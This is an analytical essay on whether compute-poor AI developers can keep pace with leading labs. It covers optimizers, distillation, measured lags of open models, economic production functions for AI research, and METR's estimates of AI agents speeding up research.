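The optimizer Muon is the best example of a valuable method that began with very little compute. Keller Jordan and collaborators developed it in late 2024 while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Ordinary optimizers adjust each parameter more or less separately. Muon updates a whole matrix of parameters together and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it.

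In February 2025, Moonshot reported that adding weight decay and adjusting the size of the updates let Muon train larger models, according to Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight*. At K2's scale, training with Muon could become unstable, so the Kimi Team added a fix called QK-Clip, then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss. The team had chosen Muon because good human-written text is running short, which makes it important to learn more from each token. K3 uses a further version of Muon that treats each attention head, one of the parallel units that compare tokens, separately.

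An idea from a hobbyist contest reached one of the largest open models in less than two years. But hobbyists could not have done all of the work, because the instability was a problem of large models and K2's training took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

Muon also makes up for much less than a tenfold gap in compute. In the tests described earlier, its compute multiplier over AdamW ranged from about 1.1 to 2. Even at 2, a developer would need more than three such inventions to close the gap. Their gains would have to multiply fully, and the developer would have to keep rivals from using any of them. Moonshot published its version of Muon, so any laboratory with more compute can use it too.

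### Copying the leaders

Knowing that something is possible makes it easier to do. After OpenAI announced o1, several laboratories released reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Ho also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Academics who knew only the outline of its design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, and took about half the compute. Newcomers can also catch up quickly. Willison (2025) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, as saying that many Chinese companies needed only six months to get close to the best open models, and that some had started after DeepSeek's success.

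But even perfect copying would give the follower only the leader's software, and the tenfold gap in compute would remain. If the follower then takes three months to train a new model, the leader's effective compute grows another 2- to 2.7-fold in that time, at the rates used above. Copying also rarely supplies everything a developer needs to know. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, for example, still use more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

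Leaders and followers also copy each other. Large laboratories read the papers that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish, and researchers move both to and from richer companies. More recently, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start its fine-tuning. Followers probably gain more because leaders have more worth copying, but Ho doubts that they gain close to ten times as much.

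### Learning from the leaders' models

Distillation is the route that most clearly favours the compute-poor, because they can learn from an expensive model without paying to train it. DeepSeek demonstrated the method on its own reasoning model, R1. It wrote out 800,000 examples, mostly with R1, and used them to fine-tune smaller models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. Ho gives the results on AIME (a hard mathematics competition), MATH (easier competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions):

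| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's ability on MATH but little of its ability on GPQA, where guessing scores 25%. Ho estimates that the Qwen models would otherwise have needed several times as much pretraining to reach the same GPQA scores, and orders of magnitude more to reach the same MATH scores.

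The examples came to about 4 billion tokens, so one pass through them with the 32-billion-parameter model takes less than $10^{21}$ FLOP. But Alibaba had already trained that model on about 18 trillion tokens, which takes $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, nearly as much as all of R1's training. Distillation turned an ordinary model into a reasoning model with very little extra compute, but it still needed a good model to start from.

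The evidence on broader abilities is more limited. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. OpenAI's mini models seem to be several times smaller than the models they learn from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts. From these cases, Ho guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Considering all three routes, Ho concludes that compute-poor developers "probably can't fully make up" for the gap, while allowing that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change that.

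Even this may overstate how much distillation helps. Beren Millidge, who works at a small American lab that distils from other models, argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that the largest gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In this kind of training, a model learns from its own attempts, so another model's answers are of little use. Distilled examples help it start solving problems, but DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without any, and that version still learned to reason, though less efficiently. Diverse tasks and reliable grading are harder to get than distilled examples, and a developer has to build them itself.

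Lambert similarly argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Chinese developers mainly use other models' outputs in early fine-tuning, with around a million prompts, before a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that distillation matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning.

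It is hard to tell from outside how much K3 owes to distillation. In *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Moonshot distilled it partly from Claude, and probably largely from Anthropic's Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came too late to have any effect. Moonshot announced K3 37 days after Fable 5 came out, which leaves time for some late fine-tuning but not for Fable 5 to have shaped most of the model. Earlier Claude models could still have helped. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected up to 100 billion tokens.

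The leaders can also withhold their best models. According to the newsletter Interconnect, that would hurt independent laboratories most, but only for a while, because China could develop its own industry of experts who write training data. Distillation's lasting advantage may be that it costs less than hiring those experts.

### DeepSeek's GPU-hours

DeepSeek is the usual example of a compute-poor developer that caught up. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts V3's full training at 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. Meta reports 11 times as many, 30.84 million hours on H100s, for Llama 3.1 405B, which was released five months earlier. The H800 is the Chinese-market version of the H100 and has slower connections between chips, so better hardware does not explain the difference.

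Most of the difference in training compute comes from the design of the models. They read similar amounts of text (14.8 trillion tokens for V3 and about 15.6 trillion for Llama), but V3, a mixture of experts, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion, about 11 times as many. V3 still matched or beat Llama on most benchmarks, so DeepSeek overcame a tenfold difference in training compute in this comparison. But Meta had chosen a dense design, which is simpler to train though less efficient, when mixtures of experts were already well known. The result therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek would have the same advantage over every compute-rich laboratory.

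V3's famously low training cost, about $5.6 million, is the 2.788 million GPU hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek states in its report that this excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. R1 was built on V3, so any cost given for R1's reinforcement learning alone excludes most of the compute used to produce R1.

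Epoch AI estimates R1's total training compute at $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. For o1, Ho gives a "speculative guesstimate" of $4 \times 10^{25}$, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training. If that is right, DeepSeek came close to o1 on some benchmarks with a tenth of the compute, four months after OpenAI previewed o1.

R1 was released at an unusually good time for a follower. Reasoning had just produced one very large improvement, and other laboratories could reproduce it without a bigger pretraining run. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release. That low was temporary, so it is not a good basis for predicting the usual lag.

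### The lag in 2026

In 2026, Chinese developers released a series of large open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They included DeepSeek-V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from the food-delivery company Meituan. Gordon (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on Chinese-made chips. Moonshot's K3, announced on July 16, was the largest of the series. According to Kimi's launch post (2026), K3 ranks behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but scores higher than either on some tests.

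Analysts measure the lag by finding when the best closed models first reached the open model's score, so the lag depends on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, places K3 on two composite scales, Artificial Analysis's index and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first gives more than half of its weight to tasks for agents and short coding problems, while the second weights each benchmark by its estimated difficulty. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks the general Capabilities Index and a version for cybersecurity. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the lag in days, and *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises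 a report by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01 | K3, Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Semafor | Best open models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
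| 凤凰网 | Leading open models, composite ranking | 2 to 5 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 |

The lag is shortest for everyday coding and office tasks, which developers can target directly. Public benchmarks may also make the lag look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions no developer can train on. The lag in general ability seems to be about four to six months, and longer on unfamiliar or demanding work.

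At the growth rates used earlier, a lag of four to six months means a 2.5- to 7-fold gap in effective compute. To stay that close with a tenth of the leader's compute, a developer would need distillation, copying and its own inventions to make its compute only 1.4 to 4 times as effective as the leader's. That fits Ho's guess that distillation narrows the gap several-fold. But the calculation assumes steady growth, and the leaders' best models have sometimes improved with little extra training compute.

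The projected lag is also longer than the measured one. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, in March 2027. That is a lag of 11 months, whereas K3 matched models that were only about five months old. The forecast extends a trend line, so it is less certain than the measured lag. But Mythos Preview was well ahead of earlier models, and a team that is five months behind today's ordinary releases may take much longer to match a large jump.

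If AI progress speeds up, a team that stays the same number of months behind will fall further behind in ability. By Epoch AI's figures, open models lagged closed ones by four months in early 2026, which was equivalent to eight points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

K3's size can make Moonshot seem to have more compute than it does. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. Even if it was trained on 50 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as K2, its training would have taken about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. That is a thirtieth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in the year. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post guessed that Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 use 6 and 12 times as many active parameters as K3, but they had first put K3's active parameters at 65 billion, so these guesses could easily be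 wrong by a factor of two.

The chip shortage affects Chinese laboratories as a group. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, says they "talk about it all the time". Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it couldn't serve everyone. But having fewer users can also leave more compute for training. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert suggests that Chinese laboratories can devote a larger share of their compute to training because AI adoption started later in China. The gap in training compute may therefore be smaller than the gap in total compute.

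These developers are large by ordinary standards but still compute-poor. Ho thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and could widen as American companies build huge data centres. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

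### Winning on one task

A team with very little compute has its best chance on a narrow task. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (2025) has 7 million parameters, fewer than most of the models in the small experiments described earlier. It solves puzzles by applying a two-layer network repeatedly, revising a draft answer and a set of working notes each time. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids, and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large general model from Google, scored 37% and 5%.

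The result shows how inefficient a general model can be on a particular kind of problem. But the Tiny Recursive Model learned from examples of these puzzles and can't do anything else. It can't read a question in English, so it has no compute multiplier on most benchmarks. General models soon passed both of its scores by a wide margin, and nobody has shown that the same design gives similar savings in a language model.

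Compute-poor teams have more room to compete on commercial tasks, because price matters as well as ability. 凤凰网 reports that GLM-5.2, which costs $4.40 per million output tokens, beat Fable 5, which costs $50, in a test of designing web pages from a single request. A company can also skip pretraining by building on another company's model. Gordon notes that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's Kimi models. Such a company still needs good data about its own task and enough compute for fine-tuning.

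### Is fast catch-up evidence for data?

In the June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that data must be the main driver of progress because followers catch up so quickly. He cites Epoch AI's finding that open models are four months behind. Followers can obtain data by collecting a leading model's answers through its public interface, but this doesn't give them its training settings or small changes to its architecture. If those secrets accounted for most progress, he reasons, catching up would be harder than it is.

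The argument assumes that methods are hard to copy, but often they aren't. Moonshot published its work on Muon, and DeepSeek published its attention design and GRPO. Other labs reproduced reasoning models within months of o1, though OpenAI had kept its method secret. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. If methods spread nearly as fast as data, we can't infer from a short lag whether methods or data matter more.

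Another difficulty is that Patel defines data broadly enough to include reinforcement learning, because the model produces many attempts and trains on the successful ones. By that definition, data does drive much of recent progress, but a follower can't download this kind of data from a rival. It has to build the tasks and graders and use its own compute to generate the attempts, which is why Millidge doubts that losing access to American models would slow Chinese developers much. Millidge also believes that most software progress comes from data, so a person can accept Patel's conclusion and still reject this argument for it.

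A four-month lag also needs less explaining than it seems to, because followers with equal software and a tenth of the compute would already be within 7 to 10 months of the frontier. The remaining difference could come from distillation, copied methods, benchmarks that overstate followers' abilities, or leaders holding back finished models. Patel and Han's later experiment varied data and methods separately, so it is much better evidence than the lag for the importance of data.

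A crackdown on distillation could provide a more direct test. If Chinese models' lag stayed the same without access to American models, copied data could not have been essential to their catching up. If the lag grew, the cause would be harder to identify, because export controls are also limiting their developers' compute.

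## Estimating what faster iteration adds

Finding a better method or dataset takes many experiments, most of which fail, so a team that gets through them faster should find more improvements in a year. Followers can then copy them. We already count the improvements themselves under methods and data, but we can estimate how much sooner they would arrive if part of the research went faster.

### The research cycle

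In each cycle, a researcher chooses an idea, codes it, runs the experiment and interprets the result. Suppose a cycle takes 20 days, and AI assistants then make some of the stages ten times as fast:

| Stage | Days now | Days with coding 10× faster | Days with everything but running 10× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Coding | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Running | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Interpreting | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
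| Whole cycle | 20 | 14.6 | 11 |
| Speed-up | 1× | 1.4× | 1.8× |

Tenfold faster coding speeds up the whole cycle by less than 40%, because coding took less than a third of the time. Even if choosing, coding and interpreting took no time at all, the ten days of running would remain, and the cycle would be only twice as fast. In general, if a stage takes up a fraction $p$ of the cycle and becomes $s$ times as fast, the speed-up of the whole cycle is

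$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

By Amdahl's law, the time spent on other steps limits how much faster coding can speed up the whole research cycle, so the gain depends heavily on the kind of experiment. If a test of a tiny model takes five days, four of them for coding, then coding ten times as fast makes the cycle about 3.6 times as fast.

Teams code one idea while another runs, but the formula treats each experiment as if it had to wait for the result of the last one. Because the work overlaps, the number of results per month depends on whichever resource is always busy. Faster coding can produce several times as many results if the chips often stand idle, but it only lengthens the queue of experiments if they already run day and night.

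Researchers can also learn more from each cycle by choosing better experiments. If they raise the share of experiments that find an improvement from one in ten to two in ten, they double the rate of discovery with the same chips and cycle time.

### What researchers say limits them

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast as a person. The company would then have 900 times as much research labour, while its compute kept growing at the usual rate.

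Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said tasks were already waiting for compute, so extra labour would not speed up progress enormously. Their guesses for the overall pace of AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times the normal rate, far below 900.

Small experiments were an exception, because coding usually takes up most of the time they require. One researcher also thought that a shortage of talent limits fine-tuning more than a shortage of compute does. But small experiments can't replace all the large ones, since some improvements depend on scale.

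The researchers disagreed about how much better anyone could be at choosing experiments. One argued that many people are already good at it and that noisy results limit how much they could improve. Another thought that a few experiments probably provide most of the value, in which case better choices could help a lot. This matters because choosing well is one of the few ways to speed up progress without more chips.

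The interviewers spoke to only five people, all from their own professional networks. Forethought thinks this sample best represents researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The interviews also took place before AI agents could do much of a researcher's coding.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a much stronger claim in an email to Greg Brockman and Elon Musk on 12 June 2017: "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly." OpenAI (2024) published the email during its legal dispute with Musk. Sutskever thought that running many experiments in parallel was much less useful. He argued that academic laboratories could compete with Google when its extra machines only let it run more experiments. Once engineers learned to combine hundreds of chips, a large cluster could run an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time.

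In another email a month later, Sutskever wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. Researchers struggle to keep everything in their heads while they iterate if experiments take longer than that, and they use a bigger model if experiments take less time. So faster chips may not shorten the running stage at all, because teams use the extra speed to run larger experiments.

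The 95% was an opinion in an email asking for ten times as many GPUs, not a measurement. In the July email, Sutskever also said that OpenAI was "now bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas". He put a lot of weight on big experiments, but he did not think compute was the only thing in short supply.

### Experiments and final training runs

Laboratories' budgets should show how much they value experiments, but the published figures for OpenAI in 2024 appear to conflict. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute, which makes research a quarter of the two combined. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute.

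Both could be right if "training" in the first figure includes runs that did not directly produce a released model. If training took 75% of the compute and final runs took 10%, then 65% of the compute went to trial runs, failed runs, unreleased models and similar work. OpenAI has not published a breakdown that would show whether "training" includes these runs. The difference is large, because experiments used a third as much compute as training by the first figure, and up to nine times as much as final runs by the second.

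### A production function for research

To estimate what more labour would achieve with the same chips, we need a rule for how well one can replace the other. Economists often use a constant-elasticity production function, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies to AI research:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

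$Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is experiment compute, and $L$ is research labour, including work by AI systems. All three equal 1 today. When the weight $\alpha$ is 0.5, a 1% increase in either input initially raises the pace by about 0.5%. $\rho$ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$.

Suppose that compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. If $\rho$ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero and the pace approaches a ceiling:

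$$Y_{\max} = \alpha^{1/\rho}$$

With equal weights, the ceiling is $0.5^{-5}$, or 32, at $\rho = -0.2$ and $0.5^{-2}$, or 4, at $\rho = -0.5$. Without more compute, more or better researchers could then make software progress at most 32 or 4 times as fast as today. At $\rho = 0$, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, $Y = K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, which has no ceiling. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour then always makes progress ten times as fast.

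| Research labour, with compute fixed | Pace if $\rho = -0.5$ | Pace if $\rho = -0.2$ | Pace under Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.3× | 2.8× | 3.2× |
| 100× | 3.3× | 6.0× | 10× |
| 900× | 3.7× | 10× | 30× |
| 1 million× | 4.0× | 24× | 1,000× |
| Unlimited | 4× | 32× | No ceiling |

The choice of $\rho$ matters little for the effect of the first tenfold increase in labour but a great deal for the effect of further increases. For a 900-fold increase, the interviewees' guesses of 2× to 20× correspond to values of $\rho$ from about −1 to −0.07. This comparison is rough because the interviewees were guessing the pace of all AI progress, with compute still growing.

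The formula also leaves out some of the difficulties of research. Whitfill and Wu put it inside a larger equation for the quality of algorithms, $A$:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K,L)^{\lambda}$$

Here $\dot{A}$ is how fast $A$ improves, $F(K,L)$ is the production function above, and $\theta$ is a constant. If $\phi$ is below 1, further proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms improve. If $\lambda$ is below 1, some effort is wasted when people work in parallel, for example because two of them test the same idea. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, the ceiling of 32 would drop to 5.7 and the ceiling of 4 to 2.

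Forethought reports that economists' estimates of $\rho$ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings from about 2 to 100. An often-cited estimate for American manufacturing implies a ceiling of about 6. Forethought thinks $\rho$ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Extrapolating to a thousandfold increase is very risky. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI could make each worker faster and smarter. And given enough time, firms find new ways of working that make better use of the input they have most of.

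Forethought also argues that progress depends on the number of experiments, and that this number can grow without more chips. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given capability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that capability. This argument is good if experiments on models of fixed ability remain informative, but weaker if researchers have to test ideas on models near the frontier, because the frontier keeps advancing.

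Another of its arguments is weaker. Forethought rejects values of $\rho$ below about −0.3 because they imply a ceiling below 10, which it considers implausible. That opinion draws on conversations with AI researchers, but it is a guess about the number the formula should help us estimate.

### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research directly, using OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. A company that wants the most research for its money will buy more compute per employee as compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and how much more depends on the elasticity:

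$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

Here $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of compute. The data cover 27 company-years, and the estimated $\sigma$ is 2.58. A $\sigma$ above 1 means labour can replace compute fairly easily, so there is no ceiling.

They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute used to train its models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

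The answers differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute and a shrinking share on wages. If compute is the input, they shifted spending towards something that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when one input easily replaces another. But if experiments are the input, their share of spending grew even though their price rose faster than wages, which suggests that companies couldn't easily replace experiments with labor.

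Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on the report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, even though the second estimate is supposed to measure how companies trade experiments against staff.

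Adding training compute to the regression changed the first estimate of the elasticity from 2.58 to −0.10, but it should have made no difference if raw compute were the right input. Companies may have bought more compute per employee because they wanted to train larger models, regardless of wages. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

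### The slow corporation

Without good data, people fall back on thought experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute, 10 million years of work by an H100 chip:

| Company | Working time | Researchers and engineers | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | All at the median of a leading AI company |
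| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | Like a leading AI company's |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All among the world's best |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in a year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. They argue that if removing that much labour slows research at least tenfold, adding a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold. Their best guess is a speedup of about 20-fold.

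The production function gives a very different result. NormalCorp's staff have 250 times as much total working time as SlowCorp's, and AutomatedCorp's have 2,500 times as much as NormalCorp's. With $\rho = -0.5$ and equal weights, NormalCorp achieves 71 times as much as SlowCorp, but AutomatedCorp achieves only 3.8 times as much as NormalCorp. In this model, extra labour adds a great deal up to today's level and almost nothing soon after. Greenblatt and Lifland find it suspicious that returns would fall off right at the level of human researchers.

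Such a drop might occur because companies balance their spending. A laboratory hires people or buys chips depending on which it lacks, so it ends up near the point where it needs more of both. Moving far from that balance in either direction then does harm or wastes resources. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that compute for AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet in 2012, so research has not stayed near any one balance. Companies also can't pay for employees who think much faster.

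That growth in compute also creates a problem for the formula, which treats labour and compute symmetrically. If extra labour with fixed compute runs into a ceiling, so does extra compute with fixed labour. With $\rho = -0.5$, even a ten-million-fold increase in compute would have raised the pace less than fourfold, not counting the effect of hiring. Compute's share of laboratories' budgets rose, whereas the formula implies that it should have fallen as compute got cheaper and laboratories became desperately short of researchers.

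Measuring compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it allows avoids this problem. Frontier training runs grew along with total compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments laboratories could run may not have grown. Forethought says this number fell over the past decade, and that software progress would have slowed if such experiments were a true bottleneck. But the records of past models are too imprecise to rule out a moderate slowdown, and growing research teams may have partly made up for the shortage of experiments.

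An asymmetric formula might fit better than either version. Extra compute could keep helping because researchers can repeat the same tests on larger models without hiring anyone, while extra researchers would eventually run out of useful things to do with the same chips. That would explain why compute has stayed so valuable, while still limiting how much AI researchers could add. However, 27 company-years of data are not enough to test this.

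The thought experiment also has two weaknesses that make SlowCorp look worse than it should, and therefore exaggerate what AutomatedCorp would gain. First, people lose time getting started, so a week of work achieves less than a fiftieth of what a year does. Second, SlowCorp would have 500 million chips for that week, and nobody has worked out how to do research with so many chips and so little time. Its staff might do much better if the field had developed under those conditions.

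### The price of a 1% gain

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest where Muon first appeared, is one of the few places where outsiders can measure how much a research improvement helps. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time on eight H100 chips from about 45 minutes to under 2.

In July 2026, METR published an estimate of what it costs to make the training another 1% faster. Two prolific contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together gained 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort from the code and discussion behind each record. METR settled on around 16 hours per 1%, which comes to about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The cost stayed roughly the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, although we would expect later gains to be harder to find.

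That figure covers labour only. The two contributors set 25 records between them and each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips, or about $280 of compute per record. The labour for a record that took 24 hours cost about $3,600. Most of the working time went on ideas that failed, and one contributor said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Most of Forethought's interviewees said the reverse, but a speedrun experiment takes minutes, while a frontier training run can take months.

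METR then gave AI agents the same job, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 on its own running costs and its experiments. METR checked the results and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had found no real improvement. At the human rate, the two best results would have cost about $3,750 and $2,500 in labour.

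With budgets of up to about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, an agent gained at least as much as a person would have for the same money. Above those budgets, a person would have gained more, because the agents tended to use up the easy improvements and then stall. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

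Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most of these runs. Automating the human work had made compute the largest expense, even in a contest where people needed very little compute. This was partly because the agents had constant access to 32 chips and ran more tests than they needed. METR tested agents working alone, and a good researcher with an agent's help might do better than either would alone. Newer models have since replaced the two that performed best.

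### AI agents and the pace of research

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast gains in the skills that AI research needs. The gains are clearest on tasks that a computer can check, and models remain weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of METR's tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

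These results suggest that agents speed up coding much more than they speed up choosing what to test or interpreting results. If so, the speed-up for a large experiment would be closer to the 1.4× in the first table than to 1.8×.

The best evidence on the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate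 to 1.4.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

A rough calculation converts this into research speed. Suppose that Anthropic's index used to rise by 1 unit a year, half from training compute and half from software, and that it now rises by 2. If compute still contributes 0.5, software now contributes 1.5. Without the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, the index would rise by 1.2 units, of which software would contribute 0.7. AI has therefore roughly doubled the speed of software progress (1.5 divided by 0.7). If compute used to supply anywhere from 41% to 59% of the growth, the speedup is still between 2.0 and 2.3.

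That is more than we would expect from faster coding alone, based on the first table. Agents may be helping with more than coding, or coding may take up more of Anthropic's research time than in the example. The estimate may also be too high, since it depends on a guess about AI's share and the benchmarks are mostly tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

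Lorica says METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that on a naive extrapolation, AI systems could be less than a year from building their own successors without human help. But we can infer little from a twofold speed-up about where a ceiling might be. If compute is fixed and has the same weight as labour, doubling the pace takes 4 times the labour under Cobb-Douglas, 4.5 times with $\rho = -0.2$ and 5.8 times with $\rho = -0.5$. Without a good measure of how much labour the agents have added, we can't tell these cases apart, even though the last limits the total speed-up to fourfold.

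### A six-week delay to one training run

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by six weeks while other research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI development to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

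Little time is lost because researchers keep testing ideas during the six-week delay, and the delayed run can use what they find. If software improves 3- to 10-fold a year, six more weeks of progress make the run 1.14 to 1.3 times as compute-efficient as it would have been on the original date.

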